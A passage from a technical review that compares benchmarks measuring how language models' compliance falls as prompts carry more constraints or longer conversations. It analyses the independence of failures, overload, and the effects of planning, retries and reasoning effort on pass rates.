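| Gemma 2 2B | 80% | 36% | 8% | 1% | 0% | 55% |

With ten constraints, GPT-4o still met 85% of them individually, down from 94% with one. But only 21% of its responses met all ten.

A model's score with one constraint poorly predicts its score with ten. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B all scored 94% or 95% with one constraint, but between 2% and 48% with ten. Small differences in the share of individual constraints met also become large differences in the share of responses that meet every constraint. With ten constraints, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o by 8 points on individual constraints and by 27 points on meeting all ten. Each figure comes from 216 prompts, so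 a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points.

To predict the decline, Harada and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve in which the number of constraints, *n*, is the only input:

$$P_{\text{all}}(n)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bn)}}$$

The constants *a* and *b* set the height and steepness of the curve. When the fit included prompts with up to ten constraints, the curve predicted the pass rate on new ten-constraint prompts to within 2 points on average. The average error was 3 points when the fit included only prompts with up to nine constraints, 9 points with up to seven, and 15 points with up to five. An evaluator who has tested only up to five constraints therefore can't reliably predict the pass rate at ten.

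### CSE: where joint success drops below half

The decline starts earlier on CSE, the August 2026 test by Vasileva, which left out most of the constraints that models find easy. Vasileva fitted a curve to each pass rate, averaged over 15 models. With *k* constraints, the per-constraint rate is close to

$$72.0\%\times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

and the all-constraints rate is close to

$$e^{-0.376k}+0.003$$

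Each added constraint thus lowers the per-constraint rate by about 8% of its current value and the all-constraints rate by about 31%. The curves give these values:

| Constraints | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-constraint rate | 72% | 66% | 56% | 48% | 41% | 29% |
| All-constraints rate | 69% | 47% | 23% | 11% | 5% | 1% |

Vasileva fitted the per-constraint curve to prompts with one to eight constraints, and the curve then predicted the rates for nine to twelve constraints to within 0.2 points on average. Individual models follow it less closely. Ten of the 15 did better at twelve constraints than their own curves predicted, because a few types of constraint stay easy however many others the prompt contains. With each added constraint, constraints on a text's structure lost about twice as large a share of their original pass rate as constraints on its words.

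For each model, Vasileva also reports the smallest number of constraints at which fewer than half of the responses meet them all:

| Drops below half at | Models |
|---|---|
| 7 | GPT-5.5 |
| 6 | Claude 4.7 Opus |
| 4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 3 | Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| 2 | GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3 235B, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 70B, Grok 4.1 |
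| 1 | Kimi K2.6 |

Compliance drops below half at three constraints or fewer for 12 of the 15 models. Missing answer tags and refusals probably lowered some of these numbers, and Claude 4.7 Opus benefited from its higher output limit.

Compliance fell even with easier constraints. Vasileva divided the prompts at each number of constraints into easy, medium and hard groups, and by five or six constraints compliance had fallen to the same low level in all three.

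### ComplexIF: format rules and broader requirements

ComplexIF, which Xu and colleagues published in November 2026, has only one to three format constraints per task, but they are hard. On average, the 14 models tested met all the constraints 33.4% of the time with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | Share of the first score kept at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
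| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3% | 42.5% | 31.6% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.3% | 32.4% | 22.8% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 27.6% | 15.3% | 38% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 38.6% | 23.9% | 13.5% | 35% |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4% | 9.8% | 4.2% | 26% |

Apart from the two Gemini models, most models kept about a third of their one-constraint score, whether they started high or low. Xu and colleagues conclude that stronger models start higher but, with few exceptions, handle added constraints no better. In ManyIFEval, by contrast, the scores of models that started level fell at very different rates.

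The average per-constraint compliance rate did not fall as constraints accumulated. It was 33.4% on tasks with one constraint and between 33.4% and 40.1% on tasks with more. This may be partly because ComplexIF's filter kept only tasks that a strong model could solve.

Models did much better on ComplexIF's other tasks, whose requirements mostly concern things like tone and audience. On tasks with one to three requirements, 75.7% of responses met them all. On tasks with 15 to 20, 28.3% did, although that group has only 24 tasks. Models were thus more than twice as likely to meet 15 or more of these requirements as to meet three of the format constraints, so the number of constraints alone is a poor measure of how demanding a prompt is.

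### IFScale: 10 to 500 required words

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tests hundreds of constraints at once by using required words, which are easy to add more of. In its benchmark, IFScale, a model writes a business report that must include between 10 and 500 given words, taken from the annual filings of US companies. A program searches the report for each word, and the score is the share it finds. This is a per-constraint rate, so a report that omits 10 of 500 words scores 98%.

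The best of the 20 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 68.9% of the words when the list had 500. Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three shapes of decline. In threshold decay, a model stays almost perfect up to some number of words and then gets worse quickly. In linear decay, its score falls steadily. In exponential decay, its score drops early and then levels off at a low value.

The table shows two models of each shape. The number in brackets is the score converted into a number of words:

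| Shape | Model | 50 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | o3, high effort | 99.6% (50) | 98.2% (98) | 97.8% (245) | 62.8% (314) |
| Threshold | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.6% (50) | 98.4% (98) | 84.8% (212) | 68.9% (345) |
| Linear | GPT-4.1 | 98.8% (49) | 95.4% (95) | 74.0% (185) | 48.9% (245) |
| Linear | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.6% (50) | 94.8% (95) | 72.9% (182) | 52.7% (264) |
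| Exponential | GPT-4o | 82.8% (41) | 49.0% (49) | 22.2% (56) | 15.4% (77) |
| Exponential | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 78.0% (39) | 43.4% (43) | 16.6% (42) | 8.5% (43) |

The word counts suggest a simpler explanation for the exponential decay. Claude 3.5 Haiku included about 40 required words whether the list had 50 or 500, so the percentage it included fell only because the list grew. A model that writes a report of about the same length every time would produce this curve. Claude 3.5 Haiku's response time, which stayed between 9 and 12 seconds, is consistent with this.

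Writing short reports may have limited the stronger models too, because it left less room for the required words. With 500 required words, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to be a required one.

o4-mini included about 217 words from a list of 250 but only 172 from a list of 500. Its average response time fell from 436 seconds to 29, so it probably did much less reasoning on the longer list.

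Averages can also hide large differences between runs. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 27.7% on lists of 500, with a standard deviation of 40 points over five runs. One nearly perfect run and four at about 10% would produce those figures.

When models missed a required word, they usually left it out entirely, especially when the list was long. In other cases they used a related form, such as "accountable" instead of "accountability". A word's position mattered most in lists of 150 to 200 words, where models missed words from the last third noticeably more often than words from the first third. In lists of 300 or more, the misses were more evenly spread. Vasileva found that position had almost no effect with up to twelve constraints.

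Jaroslawicz and colleagues repeated a request if the model refused, returned a bare list of words or wrote an incoherent report. This probably raises the scores, because the results cover only reports that passed this screening.

### Up to 160 rules in one essay

An all-constraints rate reaches zero long before 500. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay. Five of the rules were always present: a range for the word count, a fixed first word, a fixed closing sentence, a set number of paragraphs and no exclamation marks. Each of the others required or banned a word. These are the shares of responses that met every rule:

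| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

Eliav describes the compliance rate as zero for every model by the time the number of rules reaches 80. The detailed results contain four exceptions: three of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 160 responses and one of Qwen 27B's 160.

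A model can score zero while following most of the rules. If it met each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently, it would pass fewer than 2% of prompts. By the same reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5's 23.8% at 40 rules corresponds to meeting each rule about 96% of the time. Beyond 80 rules, the all-constraints rate doesn't show whether a model misses three rules or thirty.

Eliav also varied the format of the rules (Markdown, plain text, prose or a table) and whether they appeared in the user's message or in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. No format or placement prevented the collapse by 80 rules. At 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised Claude Haiku's share of rules met by 6.6 percentage points but lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 8.7.

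Gemini 3.5 Flash also had trouble with rules written as prose or in a table. At 40 rules, its compliance was 18.1 percentage points lower with prose than with plain text. Many of the affected responses contained no essay, only what seemed to be the end of the model's own checking. Its 31.2% average at 40 rules includes these failures, so it would probably have scored higher with plain text alone.

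### Replacing words in a meaningless text

Rules for an essay all constrain the same text, so each new rule makes the writing itself harder. Kutomanov designed a test in October 2026 to avoid this. The model receives a text made of random nouns and a list of replacements, such as changing every "lake" to "stone". No replacement affects another, and a program can determine the correct word at every position.

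Kutomanov tested only GPT-4o mini, with 2,958 requests that contained 642,430 words to replace. The model could follow about 37 or 38 rules while getting at least 95% of replacements right. That limit fell to 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing.

Kutomanov also found that, with everything else equal, doubling the number of rules multiplies the odds of a correct replacement by about 0.65, which would lower a 95% success rate to about 92%. Position in the answer matters far more. Deep into an answer, doubling a word's distance from the start multiplies the odds by about 0.07, which would lower 95% to 57%.

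This model therefore had more trouble with the length of the answer than with the length of the list. The two are hard to separate in most other tests because a prompt with more constraints often needs a longer answer. With 256 rules, all nine of GPT-4o mini's answers lost the line structure completely.

### Why the limits differ so widely

The next table gives the largest number of constraints at which a model still met a given standard:

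| Test | Model | Standard | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManyIFEval | GPT-4o | Half of responses meet every constraint | 5 |
| CSE | GPT-5.5 | Half of responses meet every constraint | 6 |
| Eliav | Claude Sonnet 5 | Half of responses meet every rule | Between 20 and 40 |
| Kutomanov | GPT-4o mini | 95% of replacements are right | 37 or 38 |
| IFScale | GPT-4o | Half of the words appear | Just under 100 |
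| IFScale | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Half of the words appear | More than 500 |

GPT-5.5 is a much stronger model than GPT-4o mini, yet its limit is far lower. Much of the spread comes from the standards. If constraints succeed or fail independently, half of the responses will meet all *n* of them only when the per-constraint rate is at least

$$0.5^{1/n}$$

That is 91% for 7 constraints, 98% for 40 and 99.9% for 500. IFScale's limits in the table require only 50%.

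Applying the stricter standard to IFScale removes most of the difference from Eliav's test. When asked for 50 words, Gemini 2.5 Pro included 99.6% of them, so if misses were independent, about 82% of its reports would contain every word. When asked for 100, it included 98.4%, and only about 20% of reports would contain every word. Its limit would then be between 50 and 100 words instead of above 500.

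The constraints also differ in difficulty. When IFScale required ten words, GPT-4o included 94% of them, but it met 85% of the constraints in ManyIFEval's ten-constraint prompts, which include character and sentence counts. Eliav's added rules are all about single words, which helps explain why models could handle 20 of them while GPT-5.5 could not reliably handle seven CSE constraints.

Finally, constraints can interfere with each other. Results for GPT-4o mini, which took two of the tests, show how much this may matter. On IFScale, it included 94% of the required words when given 10 and 66% when given 50, so it fell below 95% at around ten words. In Kutomanov's test, where the rules do not compete for space in a coherent text, it stayed at 95% up to 37 or 38 rules. That limit is almost four times as high at nearly the same standard, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

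A limit measured on one kind of constraint therefore can't predict how many of another kind a model will follow. Models also seem to do worse on prompts in real use than the higher limits suggest. Kutomanov's review of earlier work describes AgentIF, a test based on the instructions of real software agents, which contain about 12 constraints on average. The best model followed every constraint in fewer than 30% of these instructions.

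### Constraints added during a conversation

Users often add requirements one message at a time, so a model has to meet requirements from earlier messages as well as the latest one. Harada and colleagues tested a version of ManyIFEval that added constraints turn by turn, and compliance again fell as the number of constraints grew.

Three other benchmarks test this directly, and their figures here come from Kutomanov's review. Multi-IF (2024) extends IFEval's prompts to three turns in eight languages. The second and third turns each add a constraint, and the earlier ones stay in force. Compliance fell at every turn for all 14 models, and OpenAI's o1-preview dropped from 87.7% at the first turn to 70.7% at the third. Models increasingly broke constraints they had met earlier, and they made more errors in Hindi, Russian and Chinese. Because each added turn also adds a constraint, these results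 can't separate the effect of a longer conversation from that of a longer list of constraints.

MMMT-IF (2024) uses conversations of up to 20 turns about images, with up to six format constraints in force at once. Averaged over three models, the share of constraints met fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth. The share also fell as more constraints were in force. Claude 3.5 Sonnet met 100% with one constraint and 74% with six, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 68% to 40%.

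When the evaluators repeated all the constraints at the end of the prompt, the share that the models met rose by an average of 22.3 percentage points. This suggests the models could often follow constraints they had missed when these were scattered through the conversation. Results from ManyIFEval also suggest this, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet met 94% of constraints when given six in a single prompt. The two tests use different constraints and tasks, so the 20-point gap between them is only a rough guide to the effect of scattering constraints.

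SEQUOR (2026) tests models over conversations of up to 50 turns, using constraints taken from real conversations and a judge model to check compliance. With only one constraint, accuracy fell by more than 11% between the first and last turns. It fell by more than 38% with several constraints from the start, and by more than 40% when constraints were added one after another. Replacing a constraint partway through brought accuracy back to its initial level, but it then fell faster than before.

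The single-constraint result is the most informative, because the list of constraints did not grow, but it is also the least certain. The judge wrongly rejected 11.5% of correct answers, which is about the size of the measured decline. A constant error rate would lower the scores at every turn without creating a decline, but a rate that rose in longer conversations could create one. Kutomanov notes that this cannot be checked from the published data.

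### Earlier replies that break the instruction

A long conversation also contains the model's own earlier replies, which may not follow the user's instructions. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, tested how such replies affect 13 models. The user's first message gives an instruction, such as to answer every question with "USA". The evaluators then insert 1 to 50 assistant replies that all say "EU" and ask the model a new question.

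In other conversations, the instruction calls for a full response. One tells the model to translate into Russian, for example, after a series of replies in French. The table shows how often models followed the original instruction, averaged over all numbers of inserted replies:

| Model | Fixed answer | Full response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 10% or 17% | 57% |
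| GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning | 64% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 19% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |

Camassa and Shiller report both 10% and 17% for GPT-5.2 with fixed answers, but by either figure it usually stopped following the instruction almost immediately. After three contradicting replies, only six of the 13 models still followed fixed-answer instructions more than half of the time. Llama 3.3 70B followed them 95% of the time even after 50 such replies. Scores on general benchmarks did not predict which models would keep following the instructions.

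For some models, compliance depended greatly on the content of the instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions that agreed with its training or with the facts, such as always saying that the earth is round, 87% of the time, but followed the reverse instructions only 6% of the time.

Most models resisted longer when they had to write full responses. Two extra tests on three models suggest that this was because the replies varied, not because the models had to think about the question. When models had to label each question "science" or "humanities", they gave in about as quickly as with fixed answers. They held out much better when they wrote varied sentences about a fixed topic, even though the user's questions were irrelevant to it.

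Some of the failures may be reasonable, since a user who keeps asking questions after 30 wrong answers without objecting might seem to have accepted them. Still, the results show that past replies can override an instruction even when it is the only one. In ordinary use, a model that replies in English by mistake adds an example of the wrong behaviour to the conversation, which could make the next mistake more likely. The effect of an occasional mistake is probably much smaller than the effect in the test, though, because the inserted replies were all wrong.

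### ComplexIF's flat result

By contrast, Xu and colleagues found no effect of length in conversations of four to ten turns. Models met constraints from the first message as often as those from just before the final reply. However, every task states its first constraint in the opening turn, so the time since the user stated that constraint always equals the length of the conversation. The study therefore can't fully separate the effect of elapsed time from the effect of length.

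In Multi-IF, the number of turns and the number of constraints rise together, while ComplexIF varies them independently. The decline in compliance on Multi-IF could therefore come mostly from the added constraints, which also lower the rate at which models satisfy all constraints in ComplexIF.

That explanation does not work for SEQUOR's single-constraint conversations, but compliance in those may fall too slowly for ComplexIF to detect. Xu and colleagues estimate that each extra turn raises the pass rate by 0.53 percentage points (standard error 0.46), with a 95% range from a loss of about 0.4 points to a gain of 1.4. If SEQUOR's 11-point decline is spread evenly over 49 turns, it is about 0.2 points per turn, which is within that range. Between four and ten turns, it would add up to little more than one point.

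SEQUOR's decline with several constraints is harder to reconcile with ComplexIF's results in this way. A steady loss of 38 points would be almost 0.8 points per turn, which ComplexIF should have detected. The decline may speed up after the tenth turn, or the type of constraint may matter.

The earlier replies are another likely reason. ComplexIF supplies prewritten ones, and in the example that Xu and colleagues print, they all follow the user's rules, which reminds the model what to do. In SEQUOR, the evaluators score every turn, and a model's mistakes can stay in the conversation and influence its later replies. ComplexIF is therefore good evidence that models can still find a constraint after ten turns, but weak evidence that they will keep following it through a long conversation containing their own replies.

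An evaluator could distinguish between these explanations by running the same conversations twice, once with prepared replies that follow the constraints and once with the model's own replies. If the scores diverge only in the second version, the model's earlier mistakes are the likely cause.

### Models missing from these tests

None of these studies includes GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4, Grok 4.8 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, though other evaluators may have tested them. The most recent models they tested include GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus on CSE, Claude Sonnet 5 in Eliav's test, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in Eliav's test and on ComplexIF. ComplexIF has no scores for OpenAI's closed models.

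Newer models will probably have higher limits. On CSE, compliance dropped below half at two constraints for GPT-5.2, three for GPT-5.4 Pro and seven for GPT-5.5. For Claude, it did so at two constraints for 4.5 Sonnet, three for 4.6 Opus and six for 4.7 Opus. Fewer refusals and a higher output limit account for some of this rise, so the trend is a poor basis for predicting a specific limit for the models of late 2026.

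## Why joint compliance falls and what raises it

As a prompt gains constraints, the share of responses that meet all of them could fall for three reasons:

1. Misses add up. If every constraint has some chance of failing, a longer list makes at least one failure more likely, even if no single constraint gets harder.
2. Models become overloaded. They overlook or mishandle a constraint more often when they have others to deal with.
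3. The task itself gets harder. The constraints apply to the same text, so each one rules out some answers that would have met the others.

Overload and a harder task both lower the per-constraint pass rate, so we cannot tell them apart from that rate alone. Overload is a weakness of the model, while a harder task would also trouble a careful human writer.

### Multiplying the pass rates

If a response meets each of *n* constraints independently with probability *p*, it meets all of them with probability *p<sup>n</sup>*. GPT-4o met 85% of the constraints in ManyIFEval's ten-constraint prompts, so under independence the expected rate of meeting all ten is 0.85<sup>10</sup>, or about 20%. The observed rate was 21%.

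The prediction fails if it starts from the pass rate on prompts with a single constraint. The table raises both rates to the tenth power:

| Model | Predicted from one-constraint prompts | Predicted from ten-constraint prompts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 100% | 82% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 43% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 20% | 21% |
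| Qwen2.5-72B | 60% | 6% | 2% |

Going from one constraint to ten would lower GPT-4o's all-constraints rate from 94% to 54% through multiplication alone, even if the model still met each constraint 94% of the time. But the per-constraint rate also drops to 85%, which lowers the all-constraints rate by more than 30 further points.

Harada and colleagues ran a finer version of this test on six models, predicting joint compliance by multiplying a separate pass rate for each type of constraint. For ten constraints, the prediction was off by 34 points on average when they measured those rates on each constraint alone, but by only 2 when they measured them in ten-constraint prompts. For the six style rules of StyleMBPP, the errors were 31 points and 1 point. So constraints get harder to follow when combined, and once the calculation allows for that, failures combine almost as if they were independent.

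Some models in the table did slightly worse than the ten-constraint prediction. This can happen even if missing one constraint doesn't change the chance of missing another, because some constraints may be harder than others. Suppose five constraints always pass and five pass half of the time, independently of each other. The average pass rate is 75%, so the formula gives 6%, but only 3% of responses would meet all ten.

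The S-shaped curve that uses only the number of constraints also came within 2 points at ten constraints, and adding information about which constraints each prompt contained did not improve that figure. Another of Harada and colleagues' models, which let the chance of success vary between prompts but not fall as constraints were added, came within 6 points. These models make very different assumptions, so a good prediction is weak evidence about the cause of the decline. Harada and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully explain it.

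### Why CSE's joint success beats the product

CSE's results seem to contradict the multiplication rule. With eight constraints, the 15 models together met 40.7% of individual constraints. The rule predicts that less than 0.1% of responses (0.407<sup>8</sup>) would meet all eight, but 5.7% did.

Part of the gap comes from pooling strong and weak models. If one model met every constraint and another met none, their average would be 50% and the formula would predict 0.4% joint success at eight constraints, although half the responses would pass. Raising each CSE model's rate to the eighth power before averaging gives about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 accounts for most of that, because it met 80.2% of constraints when given eight.

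The remaining gap, from 1.5% to 5.7%, means that failures tend to occur in the same responses. Individual models show this too. GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of constraints in prompts with six constraints. If failures were independent, about 40% of its responses would meet all six, but at least half did. For Claude 4.7 Opus with five constraints, the expected rate is 33%, and again at least half of the responses met them all.

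Failures can cluster because some prompts draw easier constraints than others, and because a refusal or a missing answer tag can fail every constraint at once. Xu and colleagues also found clustering on ComplexIF, where all 14 models beat the independence prediction, by an average of 3 points with two constraints and 6 points with three. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro met 60.5% of individual constraints in the three-constraint tasks, which predicts that it would meet all three in 22% of tasks, but it did so in 31.6%. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to some tasks making every constraint harder to meet.

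ManyIFEval shows no such surplus at ten constraints, probably because its prompts with ten constraints are so similar. Each uses ten of the same 15 constraint types, so most prompts include hard ones.

### The claim that failures are nearly independent

Vasileva concludes that constraints fail nearly independently, and that joint compliance collapses because these failures accumulate rather than because the constraints interfere with each other. The evidence is φ, the correlation between the results of two constraints in the same response. φ is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if the two constraints always pass or fail together.

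Vasileva calculated φ for 601 pairs of constraint types, separately for each model, and took the median across models. The mean was 0.067, and 54% of pairs were within 0.05 of zero. The highest values belonged to pairs that depend on the same feature of the text:

| Pair | φ |
|---|---|
| Markdown table and bulleted list | 0.517 |
| Sentence initials that spell a word, and exact sentence count | 0.501 |
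| Integers with a given sum, and a given number of distinct numbers | 0.490 |

For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences will usually fail both constraints in the second pair, even if the constraints don't interfere with each other.

These figures support weak correlation between most pairs of constraints, but even weak correlations matter when there are many pairs, and eight constraints form 28 pairs. If each constraint passed 40.7% of the time and every pair had a φ of 0.067, a standard model of correlated outcomes would give about 0.5% joint success, six times the rate if the constraints were independent.

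Vasileva also looks for negative correlations as a sign of compatible constraints, finds only one pair below −0.05, and concludes that choosing constraints carefully cannot help. But if two constraints pass with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the chance of meeting both is

$$p_1p_2+\varphi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

so a positive correlation raises joint success and a negative one lowers it. Tables and bulleted lists pass 64% and 67% of the time on average. Independence would put joint success at 43%, while a φ of 0.517 would put it at about 55%. The lack of negative correlations shows that models rarely meet one constraint at the expense of another in the same response. It doesn't show that all combinations are equally hard.

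φ also cannot rule out interference. In StyleMBPP, the licence text probably makes some models break the limit on line length. Suppose a model always includes the licence, which always produces a line that is too long. In prompts with both rules, the model then passes the licence check and fails the line-length check every time. Because neither result varies, φ cannot be calculated, even though the licence rule causes every line-length failure. To detect this, an evaluator has to compare the pass rate for line length in prompts with and without the licence rule.

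### Which constraints get harder

The studies differ on how quickly individual constraints get harder to follow as more are added. In CSE, each added constraint reduces the per-constraint rate to 92.2% of its previous value. On ManyIFEval, the same ratio works out to 98.9% for GPT-4o and 97.4% for Qwen2.5-72B. On ComplexIF, the average rate did not fall, and it was higher with two constraints than with one.

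ComplexIF's flat result is the weakest evidence about overload among these results. Adding a constraint is unlikely to make the others easier, so the rise from one constraint to two suggests that the groups contain different constraints or tasks. ComplexIF's solvability filter probably makes the decline look smaller than it is. A decline would also be hard to see over a range of only one to three constraints.

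The models tested in CSE also differ widely in how much of their compliance they keep with each added constraint, from 72.1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 97.7% for Claude 4.7 Opus. Claude's compliance rate rose from 78.9% with one constraint to 84.8% with three, then fell to 66.3% with eight.

The type of constraint matters at least as much. The table compares each constraint's pass rate alone with its average over prompts with one to twelve constraints:

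| Constraint in CSE | Alone | Average | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start each sentence with the last word of the one before | 86% | 30% | 35% |
| Exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Alternate short and long sentences | 87% | 38% | 44% |
| Sentence initials spell a word | 99% | 50% | 51% |
| Exact number of bulleted items | 99% | 67% | 68% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% | 82% |
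| Use no digits | 99% | 83% | 84% |
| Avoid a given word | 98% | 90% | 92% |

Compliance falls most for constraints that govern every sentence or the layout of the whole text, and least for those about particular words or characters.

Vasileva attributes the pattern to the effort of maintaining a constraint throughout a response. Compliance with a constraint fell faster when its average partial score was far above its pass rate, meaning that models often came close but failed (correlation −0.58). On this reading, the models understand the constraint but do not maintain it. A ban on one letter is an exception, because it needs care at every word but had an average pass rate of 51%, slightly above the 47% it had alone.

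The pattern is also consistent with the task simply being harder. A rule that applies to every sentence can conflict with other rules in many places, while a required word can go almost anywhere.

Vasileva notes that a limit of five or six constraints is close to estimates of human short-term memory, but does not claim that the two share a cause. The similarity depends on which constraints are used. In Eliav's test, Claude Sonnet 5 met all 20 rules in three-quarters of its responses.

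### Constraints that share one text

Kutomanov argues that tests such as ManyIFEval cannot measure a model's capacity for instructions, because every new constraint also changes the task. Evaluators can remove contradictions, but the remaining constraints still restrict the same text.

For example, a prompt might require exactly five sentences, at least ten words in every sentence, and exactly 50 words in total. Each requirement leaves plenty of freedom by itself, but together they force every sentence to have exactly ten words, which the prompt never states. CSE's check for contradictions would allow this set, since five times ten does not exceed 50. A model that fails may have taken all three requirements into account and still been unable to write text that meets them.

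Kutomanov's main example is the line limit in StyleMBPP, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always met when it was the only rule but almost never met when it was combined with the other five. The data cannot show how much of that drop comes from the model's limits and how much from the harder task.

A harder task explains only part of the decline. In Kutomanov's word-replacement test, where no rule affects another, GPT-4o mini still made more mistakes as the list grew. But it handled far more of these rules than the larger GPT-4o did of ManyIFEval's constraints. The tasks differ, but this suggests that list length alone explains little of the decline at ten constraints.

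Evidence for overload also comes from changing how a model distributes its attention without changing the task. Vasileva's review describes *Attend to the Active* (Lv and colleagues, 2026), in which performance fell from 60% to 48% as the number of sub-tasks grew. Models spread their attention over all the sub-tasks, including those that did not currently apply. Steering attention towards the relevant ones recovered 6 to 10 points without retraining. Qi and colleagues' finding that models attended more to the constraints when their answers failed fits this account but cannot establish the cause.

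An evaluator could compare the two explanations by asking for ten short texts in one prompt, each with its own constraint, and then for one text with all ten constraints. Both prompts contain ten constraints, but only the second applies them all to the same text. The total length of the answer should be the same in both, because length itself adds errors.

### Planning, correction and retries

Vasileva tested three ways of raising joint compliance, each on three models. A plan should help if overload came from starting to write without organising the constraints, and several attempts should fix most misses if they were random slips.

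In the planning test, Claude 4.7 Opus, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were told to plan before answering. Control prompts had the same token allowance but no such instruction. With eight constraints, the fitted per-constraint compliance rate was 64% in both conditions. Claude and GPT-5.5 always wrote a plan and DeepSeek did so 56% of the time, so ignoring the instruction doesn't explain the lack of effect for at least Claude and GPT-5.5.

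The larger token allowance did help DeepSeek. Without any planning instruction, the model kept 87.7% of its pass rate with each added constraint, up from 73.0%. Over seven added constraints, that means keeping 40% of the initial rate instead of 11%. Its joint success rate fell below half at five constraints instead of three. Much of its apparent trouble with long lists therefore came from running out of tokens before it finished.

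In the self-correction test, the same three models were asked to check and revise their own answers. The all-constraints rate rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not change for Claude. DeepSeek's gain may again come partly from having more tokens to use, because the second pass has its own token allowance. Some second passes failed, so the before-and-after comparison is not exact.

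In the retry test, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Llama 4 Maverick each wrote five responses to every prompt, and a prompt counted as passed if any response met every constraint. A model that passes a third of the time on single attempts would pass 87% of prompts if the five attempts were independent, but still only a third if it passed the same prompts every time.

The results were between these extremes. The largest gains were 22 to 24 points, where independent attempts would have gained 51 to 54. The multiplication rule describes the totals well because a model's misses can look independent across thousands of prompts. But misses on any one prompt can still be largely predictable, and another try would not fix most failures.

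Vasileva estimates that retries and self-correction let models handle one or two more constraints. Retries need a checker to pick out the successful response, so they are least useful for constraints that only a person or judge model can assess.

### More thinking and reasoning training

Letting the same model think for longer has a larger effect than telling it to plan. These are all-constraints pass rates:

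| Test | Model | Less thinking | More thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComplexIF | Qwen3.5 9B, off and on | 16.0% | 28.0% |
| ComplexIF | Qwen3.5 27B, off and on | 22.3% | 37.6% |
| ComplexIF | GPT-OSS 120B, low and high effort | 12.7% | 23.1% |
| ManyIFEval, ten constraints | o3-mini, low and high effort | 53% | 78% |

Thinking helped the Qwen3.5 models more than size did. Going from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters with thinking off added only about 7 points. Thinking also lengthened the average Qwen3.5 response from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100.

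Small gains on each constraint compound into a larger gain in joint compliance. With ten constraints, higher reasoning effort raised o3-mini's per-constraint rate from 94% to 98% and its all-constraints rate by 25 points.

Xu and colleagues suggest that thinking lets a model plan around the constraints and check them before it answers. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning on ManyIFEval does go through the constraints one at a time. CSE's planning test suggests that having extra text before the answer may matter more than the plan itself, but ComplexIF has no control with equally long output, so it cannot separate the effect of length from that of planning.

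Reasoning does not always help. With all six StyleMBPP rules, o3-mini scored 18% at low effort, 15% at medium and 37% at high, while GPT-4o scored 68% without a reasoning mode. Sampling settings can also hide the benefit of reasoning. When Qwen3.5 9B had thinking on and always chose its top-ranked token, it fell into repetitive loops and ran out of tokens on 73% of ComplexIF's format tasks, compared with 2% under the recommended settings.

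Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*. Their benchmark, MathIF, adds one, two or three constraints to 420 maths problems, from school exercises to competition questions. The best of 23 open reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint on 50.7% of prompts. On IFEval and FollowBench, reasoning models scored lower than ordinary chat models built on the same base model.

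That last comparison concerns training, while ComplexIF changes the amount of thinking in a model that has already finished training. The chat versions had training in following instructions, whereas developers often train reasoning models mainly on maths. The drop could therefore come from what the training left out, and not from reasoning itself. MathIF's results also vary widely among reasoning models of the same size:

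| Model with 32 billion parameters | Met every constraint |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 40.2% |
| s1-32B | 21.0% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 15.5% |

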